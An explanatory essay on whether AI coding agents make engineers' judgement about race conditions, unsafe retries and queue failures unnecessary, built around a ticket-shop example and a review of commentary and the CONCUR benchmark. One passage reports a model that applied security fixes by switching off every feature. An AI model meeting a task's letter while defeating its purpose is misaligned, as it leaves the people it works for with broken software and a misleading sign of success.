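# Will AI coding assistants make engineers' judgement about concurrency and failure handling unnecessary?

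## What are race conditions, retries and queue failures, and what has to be decided about them?

Race conditions, unsafe retries and queue failures are software faults that depend on timing. They fall under concurrency, where a program has several operations in progress at once, and failure handling, which is what a program does when something it relies on, such as a network or a payment service, breaks or doesn't respond. A program can contain such a fault and still work every time its author tries it out. Software engineers have traditionally decided what should happen in these cases.

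Coding agents let other people do that work. A coding agent is an AI model that reads and edits files, runs commands and tests, and works through a software task with little prompting. "Coding assistant" is the wider term, which also covers chat and autocomplete tools. Someone with no training in software can describe an online shop to an agent and get one that takes orders. Vibe coding means accepting the code an AI model writes because the program seems to work, without reading it. Whether someone who works this way still needs an engineer's judgement depends largely on what that judgement consists of.

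Suppose a small online shop has one concert ticket left. When a buyer clicks "buy", the shop's program looks up the stock, lowers it by one and asks a card service to charge the buyer. It then puts a message in a queue, and a separate mail program later picks up the message and sends a confirmation.

### One ticket, two buyers

The shop's server sells the ticket in two steps. It reads the stock and, if the stock is at least one, writes back a number that is one lower. Anna and Ben click at almost the same moment, and the server handles both requests at once. Each request's read comes before its write, but nothing else fixes the order, which leaves six possible orders, or interleavings.

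| Order of the steps | Result |
|---|---|
| Anna reads, Anna writes, Ben reads, Ben writes | One sale |
| Anna reads, Ben reads, Anna writes, Ben writes | Two sales |
| Anna reads, Ben reads, Ben writes, Anna writes | Two sales |
| Ben reads, Anna reads, Anna writes, Ben writes | Two sales |
| Ben reads, Anna reads, Ben writes, Anna writes | Two sales |
| Ben reads, Ben writes, Anna reads, Anna writes | One sale |

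In the top and bottom rows, the later buyer reads a stock of zero, so the program turns that buyer away and the last "write" changes nothing. In the other four rows, both buyers read "1" before either has written, and the shop sells the same ticket twice. A race condition is a fault like this, where the result depends on the order in which simultaneous operations run. The stock record ends at zero in all six cases, as the owner expects, so the double sale may go unnoticed until two people turn up for one seat.

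Professional code has had this fault too. In *ACIDRain*, Warszawski and Bailis (2017) illustrate it with a four-line bank withdrawal, in which two simultaneous requests for $99 from a balance of $100 pay out $198. They also audited 12 popular shop applications, several with commercial support, and found 22 faults that a customer could exploit by sending simultaneous requests. Nine of the 22 corrupted the stock count.

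The number of interleavings grows quickly with the number of steps. Two operations of n steps each fill 2n places, and choosing which n places belong to Anna determines the whole order, so the number of orders is C(2n, n) = (2n)!/(n! × n!). For n = 2, this gives the six above. For n = 10, a modest length for a real purchase, it gives 184,756, and adding a third buyer with ten steps raises the number to more than five trillion. Many of those orders may be harmless, since only steps that touch the same data can conflict, but someone still has to work out which ones do harm.

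A passing test covers very little of this. If the owner tests the shop by buying one ticket, no second operation is running, so the fault cannot appear. A test with two buyers tries only one ordering of their operations each time, and some orderings are much rarer than others. Suppose 5 milliseconds pass between the read and the write, and the two buyers click at random moments within the same minute. Their purchases collide only if they click within 5 milliseconds of each other, which happens about once in 6,000 tries. An owner who ran that test a thousand times would still have roughly an 85 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong.

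Sending more traffic improves the odds, but *Runtime Instrumentation for Reactive Components (Extended Version)* (2024) points out that success depends on which interleavings run, not on how heavy the load is. *Effective Technical Reviews* (2024) stresses that it is also hard to measure how many of the possible interleavings a set of tests has covered. For eight of their 22 attacks, Warszawski and Bailis had to widen the dangerous gap by adding a 200-millisecond delay between the application and its database. Specialised tools control the order directly. *Fray* (2025), a testing platform for Java programs, runs one thread at a time and picks which goes next, so it can force a chosen interleaving and replay it later.

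Low traffic makes the fault less likely to appear but doesn't remove it. A small shop may run for years before two customers' requests collide, but anyone who suspects the fault can send thousands of requests to trigger it. Thieves did this to Flexcoin, a Bitcoin exchange, in March 2014, and it closed after losing all the coins it held.

The usual solution is to make the read and the write indivisible. A database can carry out "lower the stock by one if it is at least one" as a single step, so two purchases can only happen one after the other, and either order gives a correct result. Where the work does not fit into one step, a program can use a lock, a marker that only one operation can hold at a time, so that Ben's purchase waits until Anna's has finished. The program has to hold the lock from the start of the read to the end of the write. If it locks the two steps separately, another purchase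 can still change the stock between them. The computer scientist Lampson (2021) warns against this mistake in *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design*. He adds that locking is hard to debug because a program that skips a lock will still work most of the time.

Database transactions group several steps into a unit, but many databases only weakly separate simultaneous transactions by default. A setting called the isolation level controls how strictly they are kept apart. Five of the 22 faults that Warszawski and Bailis found arose from the weak default. The other 17 arose because the code had not grouped its steps properly, and changing the isolation level would not have prevented them.

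Locks also bring a new fault, called deadlock. Say the shop has one parking space left, and both buyers want the ticket and the space. Anna's purchase locks the ticket and then asks for the space. Ben put the space in his basket first, so his purchase locks the space and then asks for the ticket. Each purchase now waits for a lock the other holds, and neither will ever finish. Deadlock too depends on the interleaving, because if Anna's purchase gets both locks before Ben's begins, nothing goes wrong. Lampson gives the standard remedy, which is to rank the locks and have every operation take them in that order. Many databases instead detect the deadlock and cancel one of the transactions, so the shop's program needs a plan for cancelled purchases.

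### The charge that gets no answer

Anna now has the ticket, and the shop's program sends the card service a request to charge her $50. After ten seconds without an answer, the program stops waiting. In *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, an article for the payments company Stripe, Leach lists the points at which such a call can fail: while the connection is being made, while the service is doing the work, or after the work is done but before the reply gets back. If the connection never opened, the program can safely try again because Anna can't have been charged, but a timeout is harder to handle because the program can't tell whether she was.

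| What really happened | What the shop's program receives | If it tries again | If it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request got lost | Nothing | One charge | No charge, and a lost sale |
| The charge went through and the reply got lost | Nothing | Two charges | Anna has paid and has no ticket |
| The request is still on its way | Nothing | Two charges | Anna pays later and has no ticket |

The second column is the same in every row, so the program cannot tell from the silence whether the request or the reply was lost. It has to follow the same rule in both cases, even though retrying is right only if the request was lost. More careful code on the shop's side cannot recover information that never arrived. The program can ask the card service whether the charge exists before it retries, which often settles the matter. However, *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that this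 check can fail for the bottom row, a late commit, where the request takes effect after the sender has stopped waiting.

It helps to make the repetition harmless. An operation is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. "Mark seat 14 as sold to Anna" is idempotent, but "lower the stock by one" is not. Charging a card is not idempotent either, but an idempotency key can make it so. This is a label that the shop's program creates for the purchase and sends with the request. The first time the card service receives the key, it makes the charge and stores the result under that key. If it receives the key again, it returns the stored result without charging the card again. All three rows of the table then end in a single charge, provided the program keeps trying until it gets an answer.

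The idea is older than computers. *Building on Quicksand* (Helland and Campbell, 2009) traces it to purchase orders with printed serial numbers. If an order seemed to have been lost, the clerk sent the same form again unchanged, and the serial number kept anyone from filling the order twice.

However, the key is easy to get wrong. Every attempt at the same purchase has to use the same key. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, warns developers to create the key once and pass it to every attempt, because a key that changes defeats the purpose. If Anna loses patience and clicks "buy" again, and the program makes a new key for the second click, the card service has no reason to treat the two requests as one. Lampson says payment pages that ask customers not to hit the back button do so because their builders got this wrong.

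Keys also work only if the card service accepts them, and only on the terms in its service contract, which is what the service documents and guarantees about its behaviour. Under Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, keys in the older version of its interface can lapse once they are at least 24 hours old, and a request with a lapsed key counts as new. A shop whose program crashed on Friday evening and repeated its unfinished charges on Monday could therefore charge people twice, even with correct keys on every request. Other services have other rules. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) proposes a common format for the web, but it was still a draft as of October 2026, and the payment companies it lists use several names for the key.

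### The confirmation that arrives twice, or never

The shop leaves a message in a queue instead of sending Anna's email during the purchase, so a slow mail server doesn't keep her waiting. The mail program takes messages from the queue when it is ready, and if it crashes, the messages wait in the queue.

The mail program has to send the email and record that it has dealt with the message, and it can crash between the two. The order of these two lines of code determines whether a crash there loses the email or repeats it. The documentation of Apache Kafka, a widely used system for passing messages, describes both cases. If the program records first and crashes before sending, Anna never gets her email. This is at-most-once delivery, where messages may get lost but never repeat. If it sends first and crashes before recording, it will send the email again after it restarts. This is at-least-once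 delivery, where no message gets lost but some may come twice.

Queues commonly default to at-least-once delivery, which can produce duplicates even when nothing crashes. Amazon's queue service, SQS, keeps copies of each message on several servers. AWS's *Amazon SQS at-least-once delivery* explains that if one of those servers is unavailable when the mail program deletes a message, its copy survives and the program may receive it again. AWS tells developers to make their processing idempotent. For Anna's email, that might mean keeping a list of the orders the shop has already confirmed, though the program can also crash after sending an email and before adding the order to the list. The list makes duplicates less likely, but they remain possible unless the mail service itself accepts a key that identifies repeated requests. Kafka offers exactly-once delivery between its own queues, but according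 to its documentation, exactly-once delivery to outside systems generally needs support from those systems.

Messages can also arrive in the wrong order. If Anna changes her seat a minute after paying, the shop queues a confirmation for seat 14 and then one for seat 20. AWS's *Amazon SQS standard queues* describes ordering in standard queues as best-effort, so the email about seat 14 may arrive last and send her to the wrong seat. Amazon also sells queues that keep messages in strict order.

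Then there is the message that fails every time. Suppose Ben, for an earlier concert, typed an email address that makes the mail program crash. The program restarts, takes the same message from the queue and crashes again. In a queue with strict order, everyone behind Ben now waits for good. The usual remedy is a dead-letter queue, a holding place for messages that have repeatedly failed. Someone has to decide how many failures are enough. AWS's *Using dead-letter queues in Amazon SQS* notes that with a limit of one, a single failure is enough to push a message out. The same page advises against using a dead-letter queue where exact order matters, because later messages overtake the one set aside. Nor do messages stay there for ever. In AWS's example, one that has spent a day in a standard queue and then moves to a dead-letter queue with a four-day limit disappears after three more days.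 If nobody at the shop looks in that time, Ben's confirmation is gone, and the shop will have no sign of it except a complaint from Ben. (How code written by AI models copes with such queues is a matter for later.)

### Noticing, choosing and checking

The judgement the shop needs covers three separate jobs, and a person or a program may be good at one and poor at another.

Noticing is seeing that a correctness question exists. The owner tests the shop by buying a ticket, pays and gets the email. They would not learn from this test to ask what happens if Ben clicks at the same time. To think of that question, they have to know that a server handles requests simultaneously and that reading and writing the stock are two steps. Someone who does not know this will not think to ask a coding agent about it, so the question comes up only if the agent raises it unprompted.

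Someone has to decide which behaviour is acceptable, and often no single answer is right for every shop. Some of the applications that Warszawski and Bailis tested let customers order goods that had run out, and they had to switch this feature off before overselling counted as an error. Helland and Campbell describe a choice between over-provisioning, where the business never promises what it may not have and turns away some sales it could have made, and over-booking, where it takes the sale and sometimes has to apologise. They would ship a Harry Potter book based on a rough estimate of the stock, but they would not do this with the only Gutenberg Bible.

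For concert seats, they describe a middle course familiar from online ticket sales. A seat is "available", "purchase pending" or "purchased", and a pending seat becomes available again if the purchase isn't completed within a few minutes. Someone also has to choose the time limit. If it is too short, Anna loses her seat while looking for her card. If it is too long, a ticket tout can tie up the best seats without paying for them.

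Choices like these have a business side and a technical side that are hard to settle separately. Suppose the card service in the example of the timed-out charge accepts no keys. Let p be the chance that the charge went through, D the cost of a double charge and L the cost of a lost sale. Retrying costs p × D on average, and giving up costs (1 − p) × L if the shop can find and refund stray charges cheaply. Retrying is therefore better when p is below L/(D + L). If a double charge costs $60 (refund, bank fee, ill will) and a lost sale costs $15, the threshold is one in five. Only the owner can say whether those amounts are about right, but the owner probably doesn't know p, which depends on how the card service fails. If the service does accept keys, the shop can retry without risking a double charge, and the owner doesn't have to choose. So an engineer who asks the owner which outcome is worse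 before reading the service contract may be asking an unnecessary question. The contract also matters if the owner insists on avoiding both outcomes, because the card service may not make that possible.

A choice has to cover what must happen as well as what must not. Lampson observes that code which does nothing satisfies every "nothing bad happens" rule. For example, a ticket shop that sells nothing satisfies the rule against selling the same ticket twice.

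Checking means confirming that the program behaves the way someone has chosen. Suppose the agent reports that it has added a lock. If the owner buys another ticket and the purchase goes through, that doesn't show the lock works, because the purchase would go through even if the lock did nothing. To test the lock, a tester pauses Anna's purchase between the read and the write, lets Ben's run, and then counts the tickets sold. To test the card charge, the tester cuts the connection after the service has charged the card but before its reply arrives, lets the program retry, and counts the charges.

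In the audit by Warszawski and Bailis, a tool did much of the detection by reading the database logs and flagging pairs of operations that might conflict, a median of 726 per application. It could not determine which pairs mattered, because that depends on the rules a shop sets for its stock, gift cards and baskets. Once the researchers had decided on those rules and limited the tool to the relevant data, the median fell to 37. The analysis then took less than half an hour per rule, most of it spent finding the right table and column names, while triggering and confirming a single attack took about two hours.

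## Who says this judgement will become unnecessary, and who says it will not?

Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, argues that people no longer need to be engineers to build software. In February 2026, he predicted that by the end of the year everyone would code and the title "software engineer" would start to go away (Fortune, 2026). He explained his reasons that spring in Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*. He said Claude Code had written all of its own code for over six months, and that his team's designer, its product manager and a manager who hadn't coded in 15 years were all writing software with it. The winners of a recent hackathon, he added, were mostly not professional engineers, and included an electrician, a doctor and a carpenter.

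Those who say this judgement will become unnecessary argue roughly that models now write correct code for a growing share of software, and that people without training already get working programs from them, so users need only say what they want. Users still make the choices, and agents check the code. In June, in Fortune's *Anthropic Claude Code creator* (2026), Cherny described having several Claude agents review code from different perspectives, and said "we catch pretty much every bug". The argument omits the need to notice what has to be decided. For example, a shop owner who has never thought about simultaneous buyers won't mention them.

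Cherny's claim is narrower than the slogan "coding is solved". He told Platformer that the full sentence was "coding is solved for the kinds of coding that I do", which means small, fairly simple codebases. He said the model still makes mistakes in large and complicated ones. The ticket shop's code is small, but two steps are enough to sell one seat twice, so it isn't obvious whether his claim covers it.

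His examples are also weaker than they look. The manager, Fiona Fung, is experienced. She started her career in the early 2000s on Visual Studio, Microsoft's programming tool, as she recounts in Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org*. An entry in the hackathon only has to work when its author demonstrates it, and the ticket shop would pass that test too.

In *Coding is not solved*, the programmer Krystian Wojcicki (2026) gives a small example of a model needing an engineer's judgement. He had it write a cache, which keeps answers a program has already fetched so that it needn't fetch them again. If ten requests for the same item arrive while the first fetch is still running, the answer isn't in the cache yet, so each request starts its own fetch unless the code makes the later ones wait. The model could evidently write the code for this, but left it out until Wojcicki told it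 to put it in. This is one anecdote from May, and stronger models have come out since.

Cherny also relies on extensive checks. In a September passage that the programmer and blogger Simon Willison reproduced, he wrote that production code from Claude should meet a higher bar than human code. To hold it to that bar, he wrote, Anthropic uses lots of tests, automated code and security reviews, and daily runs of fuzzers (programs that feed software large amounts of unusual input to make it fail). A designer who ships code at Anthropic has all these checks in place, while the shop owner has only those the agent happens to set up.

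Laurie Voss, a co-founder of the npm software registry, makes a version of the argument that gives more weight to choosing. Voss assumes that the costs of reviewing, fixing and operating code will collapse as the cost of writing it has. In the passage Willison quotes, Voss says the remaining work is finding out what people want, "defining it precisely", and making it pleasant to use. That is plausible, but a precise definition of "sell tickets" has to include what happens when a card charge gets no answer, so whoever writes the definition still has to notice that this can happen.

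### Three claims that people run together

People in this debate mix up three claims: that models will write correct code, that people with no training or experience in building software can direct models to write it, and that fewer engineers will be needed. Each can be true without the others. Cherny touches on all three in one interview.

Wojcicki's model wrote the right code once an engineer had asked for it, which fits the first claim but not the second. The second claim could also hold without the first. An agent whose first drafts are often wrong might still help a non-specialist build a sound ticket shop if it asked good questions and tested its work thoroughly enough.

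The third claim doesn't follow from the first two. Cherny expects some companies to need fewer engineers, because each one gets more done, and others to need many more, because they will take on more projects. His prediction of "100 times more" counts everyone who writes code or uses agents to write it, not only people who would be called engineers today. The third claim could also be true even if the first two were false, because a company can dismiss its engineers and accept the faults.

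| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Models will write correct code | An agent gets complete rules for the shop, covering simultaneous buyers and unanswered charges, and its program still breaks them when a tester forces the awkward cases |
| Non-specialists can direct them to it | Engineers and non-specialists build the same shop with the same agent, and the non-specialists' shops fail those tests more often |
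| Fewer engineers will be needed | Employers go on paying for as much engineers' work as before, or more, where agents write nearly all the code |

The second test needs both groups. If the engineers' shops fail just as often, the trouble is with the model, whoever directs it.

### "Nobody understood it by reading it anyway"

Some experienced programmers accept that someone must check the code but don't think this requires reading it. Willison wrote in August 2026 that reading every line has never been the most effective way to validate a change. These programmers also argue that agents can build and run tests on a scale no human team could manage. Agents can write fuzzers, record traces of what a program did step by step, and write property tests, which state a rule such as "never sell more tickets than there are seats" and generate many cases to try to break it.

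The first premise is hard to dispute for timing faults, because the steps of even two short purchases can interleave in too many orders for anyone to read through.

The most impressive example is Bun, a program for running JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from one programming language to another in 11 days. The change added more than a million lines, more than he could have read in that time. He relied instead on agents that looked for faults in one another's code and on a test suite with a million assertions, which worked on both versions because it was written in a third language. Willison relays Sumner's account that Claude Code has used the new version since June and hardly anyone noticed. At list prices, the model's work would have cost about $165,000.

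Paul Dix, who founded the database company InfluxData, concluded from a million-line translation of this kind that AI can produce highly sophisticated software "if you can build a verification system and give proper direction" (quoted in Willison, 2026). That condition matters here because the ticket shop, unlike Bun, does not already have tests that define correct behaviour. Someone has to decide what its tests should check for, as Warszawski and Bailis had to for their audit tool.

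Lampson's point about code that does nothing matters in practice, as a games company called Spawn found when its rules were incomplete. Agents run nearly all of Spawn's development, and its founder, Jacob Sansbury, had GPT-6 Astra apply the fixes from a security review. In an account that Willison quotes, every feature then stopped working, because the model had "made the insecure things secure by turning them off".

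Large-scale testing also produces false alarms. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Dan Luu describes a workplace with three months' worth of regression tests, where one or two engineers had the job of sorting through the failures and repairing the test generator. Perhaps agents can do that too.

This is a strong argument about checking, but it takes noticing and choosing for granted. It would count against the argument if agents that had the right rules and could test as much as they liked still approved programs with a deliberately planted race condition. A later section covers whether they do.

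### The last 30 per cent

Addy Osmani makes the best-known argument for keeping engineers involved in *The 70% Problem*. He says AI produces a working first draft in seconds, and he puts that draft at 70 per cent of the job. The other 30 per cent takes longer and includes "the race condition that only shows up under load". He argues that finding such problems takes engineering judgement that AI can't reliably provide on its own. The percentages are a rule of thumb. His argument is about noticing and checking, because an engineer has to suspect the race before setting up a test for it.

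Osmani has since dropped part of his case for human checking. By June, in *Agentic Code Review* (2026), he thought the idea of a human reading every line "is over", because agents write far more than anyone can read. He still wants people to answer for the result, decide whether a change is worth making, and guard the places where mistakes would do serious harm. He also wants them to look for missing requirements, because he finds that a model reviews the code in front of it and rarely flags a requirement that nobody thought to write down. He doesn't expect that to change soon, so the need for people to notice what is missing is the part of his earlier argument that he holds to most firmly.

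Osmani thinks the amount of human attention a program needs depends on its "blast radius", the harm it does when it breaks. He thinks one person with no users can reasonably let AI review almost everything, but that code that handles payments should get tests, two different AI reviewers, a security pass and a human who owns the system. The ticket shop fits both descriptions, because it is a one-person project that handles payments from its first day. Osmani does recognise the danger when a project gains users but its author keeps working as if it had none.

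The best answer to the 70 per cent argument now comes partly from Osmani himself. In October he and two members of the Claude Code team, Morgan Westlee Lunt and Qing Wang, published *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026). The team aims to spend as little human time on review as it can without increasing incidents or reverts (changes it has to undo). According to *Claude Reviewing Claude*, by the developer paddo (2026), the number of changes merged more than doubled between June and September, while the share reverted fell by more than 40 per cent.

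That is a real result, and it is hard to square with the idea that the last 30 per cent always needs a person's close attention. It has a blind spot, though. A team reverts a change only after somebody has found something wrong with it, and a rare race can sit in merged code for months without touching either number. (In paddo's own records, a second company's model might have been useful: a different model found a serious bug in 29 of 51 changes that Claude had passed.)

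It would count against Osmani's remaining claim if agents told to build a ticket shop, with no mention of simultaneous buyers, regularly handled that case or asked about it.

### Ownership

Alex Ewerlöf (2026) argues in *Coding is NOT solved* that people can't hand over to AI the job of understanding what it builds. An AI can't pay a fine or go to prison, he says, so a human remains accountable for its work. He argues that nobody can be responsible for something they don't understand, and that people will need that understanding to repair the system when the AI fails. His essay, published on 26 September, reached second place on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and drew 476 comments within three days.

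He accepts not reading the code in four cases: personal software, prototypes that test whether an idea is feasible, throwaway automation whose results a person can easily check, and AI used as a weapon, where the user wants the harm. Elsewhere, he says the effort should depend on how much risk the business can bear, how many people a failure would affect, how well the design would contain it and how soon someone would notice it. He lists finance among the fields with little tolerance for risk.

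The argument is mainly about checking and the repairs afterwards, and its weak step is the inference that whoever is accountable for a program must understand it. The shop owner owes Anna a refund for a double charge whether or not they know what an idempotency key is. Restaurant owners are responsible for wiring they couldn't inspect themselves, and they hire an electrician to deal with it. Accountability gives the owner a reason to want good grounds for trusting the program, and understanding the code is one way to get them.

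In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, Willison (2026) says he has begun to treat agents, even for production work, the way a team in a large organisation treats another team's service. A team that needs to resize images, for example, reads the documentation for the image-resizing service and looks at its code only if something goes wrong. The Claude Code team has gone further. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's view that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase, but also its principle "You land it, you own it".

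The comparison works less well for concurrency and failure-handling faults. A badly resized image looks wrong, so its users know when to inspect the code, but a double sale leaves the stock record looking normal. Armin Ronacher, the creator of the web framework Flask, had agents write over 90 per cent of one component at his company, and he warned of systems that "appear to behave correctly but have unclear runtime behavior" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Willison also has doubts, because Claude Code has no professional reputation to lose and each success makes him more likely to trust it at the wrong moment.

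A weaker version of Ewerlöf's view still holds. The engineer Yusuf Aytas (2026) reports in *Vibe Coder vs Software Engineer* that models do better work for him when he is more prescriptive, which requires him to understand what he is trying to do. This means understanding the problem, which the shop owner may partly do, and it doesn't require reading every line of code. Ewerlöf's stronger version would be hard to defend if payment systems whose owners never read the code failed no more often, and recovered no more slowly, than systems whose owners read it.

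### Developers who went back

The last position is based on experience. In January 2026 a senior engineer in Silicon Valley wrote to the computer scientist and author Cal Newport that Claude Code had changed his job overnight, and that a week's task now took him two days. Months later he wrote again to say that features he had generated with it had crashed his company's product twice, and that his boss had told him he would be fired after a third crash. According to Newport's *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, the engineer now writes most of his code by hand and uses AI only for narrow or tedious tasks. He says that generated code looks reasonable but its bugs are hard to spot, and that people easily skip careful review when everyone is under pressure to go faster.

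This too is about whether people actually check the code. The engineer knew how to review it and had good reason to. But he is one anonymous person, and Newport doesn't say what caused the crashes, so they may have had nothing to do with timing. A reader who replied to Newport had a different problem. They had used Claude Fable to fix a nasty bug, spent days reviewing the result, and easily got it through a strict team review, but the following week they could barely explain the fix to their manager. They have also gone back to coding by hand, although their code was apparently fine.

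Other readers reported no such trouble. One had built several products with Claude Code since the start of the year, some of which were earning money, and had another company's agent review the work. That reader suspected that starting new projects instead of changing old ones had helped. The ticket shop would also be a new project, so the engineer's bad experience may not carry over to it.

Some programmers have also changed their minds in the other direction. The programmer Thorsten Ball recalls interviewing David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, who insisted that agents couldn't write code he liked. About six weeks later, Heinemeier Hansson was telling his employees how to use them. Salvatore Sanfilippo, the creator of the database Redis, says he doesn't want AI to succeed economically but that it will change programming forever. Changes of mind in either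 direction are weak evidence about how well agents handle races and retries. It would be more useful to know how many developers return to writing code by hand after a year with agents, and whether their programs then fail less often.

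## How often is concurrent code written by AI models correct?

In *CONCUR*, Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) asked 23 AI models to write small concurrent programs, then searched each program for races and deadlocks. The best model, GPT-5, solved 77 per cent of the problems on its first try. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5, and the figure also needs some explanation.

The benchmark starts from 43 problems in a standard textbook on concurrency in Java. A typical one asks for a counter that several threads can increase at once without losing any increases. (A thread is one sequence of steps within a program, such as the handling of Anna's purchase.) The researchers had Gemini rewrite the problems, partly so that a model couldn't answer from memory of the book. They checked the variants by hand and kept 72, which brought the total to 115 problems. Each prompt asked for a concurrent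 program, described how the threads should interact and limited their number. The model wrote its answer without running any code.

A program passed if it compiled and a model checker called Java Pathfinder found no errors in it.

### How a model checker finds a race

A model checker controls the order of the steps and tries the possible interleavings, usually within set limits, checking whether any of them violates a stated rule.

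Take the shop with one ticket left and the rule "never sell more tickets than there are seats". The checker keeps a record of the program's state, which here means the stock, the number of tickets sold, how far each purchase has got and what number it has read. At the start, either Anna's purchase or Ben's could take the next step. A simple checker might proceed like this:

1. It lets Anna go first wherever there is a choice. Anna reads "1" and writes "0", then Ben reads "0" and the shop turns him away. The rule holds.
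2. It returns to the last point where it could have chosen differently, just after Anna's read. It restores that state and lets Ben read before Anna writes, so both purchases have now read "1".
3. It lets Anna write and then Ben. The shop has sold two tickets for one seat, and the checker reports the exact order of steps that led there.

The checker finds the double sale on its second attempt, whereas the random two-buyer test described earlier would trigger it about once in 6,000 tries. If the checker had found nothing, it would have continued until it had tried every choice.

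The checker can also avoid repeating work. Whether Anna or Ben reads first, the state after both reads is the same, so the checker needs to explore what follows only once. The six possible orders pass through 19 states if the checker follows each branch separately, but only 13 of those are different.

Even with this saving, the number of possible orders grows too quickly as threads are added. If k buyers each take n steps, there are (kn)!/(n!)^k possible orders. With two steps each, two buyers give 6 orders, three give 90, four give 2,520 and six give more than seven million. Huang and colleagues therefore included limits on threads and repetitions in their prompts. They also limited Java Pathfinder to paths at most ten times as deep as the deepest one in their own solution, and set a time limit, which is nine seconds in their published sample settings. A pass means that the checker found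 no fault within those limits.

Tests with small limits can still find most concurrency bugs. *Learning from Mistakes*, a 2008 study by Lu, Park and colleagues, examined 105 concurrency bugs in mature software and found that 101 of them needed no more than two threads. About 92 per cent were certain to appear if a tester forced the right order on four or fewer memory accesses. The double sale is within these limits, since it involves two purchases that make two reads and two writes in total.

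There are exceptions, such as a bug in one version of the database MySQL that a check limited to a few threads would probably have missed. A monitoring thread shut down the server if any other thread had waited too long for a lock. With 2,048 worker threads, long waits became normal and the server kept crashing.

The rule matters as much as the limits. Huang and colleagues had the checker look for faults that are wrong in almost any program, rather than giving it a separate rule for each problem, like the one about seats. These faults were deadlocks, crashes from unhandled errors, and data races. A data race, which is narrower than a race condition, occurs when two threads use the same variable, at least one of them changes it, and nothing controls the order.

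Lampson warns against locking the read and the write separately. Every access holds the lock, so there is no data race, but the shop can still sell the seat twice. Java Pathfinder would catch this mistake only if the program contained a check on the number of tickets sold.

### The scores

The table gives the share of the 115 problems that a selection of the models solved.

| Model | First try | Within three tries |
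|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 50% | 62% |
| Mistral (7B) | 3% | 12% |

The right-hand column gives a model credit if at least one of its three programs passes, which is only useful to someone who can tell which one that is. The researchers had a model checker for this. A shop owner without one, whose three versions of the shop all sell a ticket when tried, would have to guess, so the first column is the relevant one for that owner.

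Trying again also helps less than one might expect. If GPT-5 had the same independent 77 per cent chance of success on every attempt at every problem, it would solve nearly 99 per cent of them within three attempts. On the same assumption, Claude Opus 4.1 would solve 97 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro 96 per cent. All three solved fewer, the last two far fewer, so they must tend to fail repeatedly on particular problems.

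Looking right is also weak evidence that a program works. Huang and colleagues scored each program with CodeBLEU, which measures how closely code resembles a reference solution. Zephyr, a small model that solved only 3 per cent of the problems, scored higher than Qwen3 32B, which solved 46 per cent.

### What the failures were

Claude Opus 4.1 is the best case to examine because the published categories account for all 37 of its failures. (For GPT-5 they cover 22 of 26, and for Gemini 3 Pro 28 of 39.)

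| What happened | Programs by Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|
| The checker or its environment broke down | 15 |
| The program crashed on an error it didn't handle | 9 |
| Race condition | 7 |
| Deadlock | 5 |
| The program didn't compile | 1 |

In the largest group of failures, 15 programs, Java Pathfinder stopped early, for example because it ran out of memory, so nobody knows whether the programs were correct. The researchers counted them as failures because the checker had been able to handle their own solutions. If all 15 were correct, the model's score would rise from 68 to 81 per cent. The checker reported a race or a deadlock in 12 of the 115 programs, about one in ten.

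Some of those deadlocks may also be fairly harmless. In the sample report that Huang and colleagues print, two worker threads wait forever for new jobs because the program didn't shut them down when it had finished. This is a fault in an exercise that is supposed to end. But a shop's server is supposed to keep running, and idle workers are normal there, unlike two purchases that block each other forever. The published results don't show how many of the five deadlocks were like the one in the sample.

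The weak models mostly failed sooner. Of Mistral's 112 failures, 103 were programs that didn't compile, which even a complete beginner would notice.

Java Pathfinder also passed some faulty programs. It passed 829 first-try programs across all the models, and the researchers inspected 115 of them by hand and confirmed that 106 were correct. Of the other nine, four passed wrong values between threads, two ended threads improperly, two had threads that never interacted, and one was incomplete.

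One of these programs was supposed to have two threads share a record of a server's status, but it gave each thread its own copy. The checker found no conflict because the threads never used the same copy. A ticket shop built this way would keep separate stock records for Anna and Ben, and would sell the last seat to both without a data race.

If GPT-5's passes contained the same share of errors, its first-try score would drop from 77 to about 71 per cent. This adjustment is rough because the sample came from all 23 models, and the better ones may have had fewer hidden errors.

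### Somebody else did the noticing

These scores measure how well a model writes concurrent code when other people have already done most of the thinking. Every prompt asked for a concurrent program, so the model never had to notice that operations might collide. The problem descriptions specified how the threads should behave, which settled many of the design choices. Java Pathfinder and the researchers checked the code. A shop owner who types "make me a website that sells concert tickets" provides none of this, and the benchmark doesn't measure how often a model would consider a case like Anna and Ben's without being told to.

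Huang and colleagues also left out problems that involve databases, because their method couldn't check the results. The ticket shop keeps its stock in a database, as did the shop applications that Warszawski and Bailis attacked. A model could do well on CONCUR and still group a purchase's database steps wrongly. The answers to CONCUR's problems are also short, single-file programs. In a large codebase, two conflicting steps may be in different files, and an agent may read only one of those files before making a change.

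The biggest difference from current practice is that the models couldn't run their code. Coding agents can, which lets them fix many ordinary mistakes. *Can Agentic LLMs Write Task-Based Parallel Code?* (Bantel, Roth and colleagues, 2026) tested five freely downloadable models, equipped with a coding agent's usual tools, on seven numerical problems such as multiplying large matrices. Each model had to solve every problem once without parallelism and once in each of four systems for splitting work between processor cores, for a total of 35 programs per model. The agents had a sample input with the correct output and were told to test with several numbers of threads. The researchers then ran the finished programs on new, larger inputs with 1 to 64 threads.

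The three strongest models each produced 29 or 30 programs with correct results, although seven of one model's "parallel" programs did nothing in parallel. The two weakest produced six and zero. Across all five, 90 of the 108 programs that an agent had compiled at least once were correct, compared with 5 of the 67 that it had never compiled. Some of that gap is due to differences between the models, since the two weakest hardly ever compiled anything. Still, in an earlier study by members of the same team, models got a single prompt and no tools, and many of their programs needed human repairs before they would compile.

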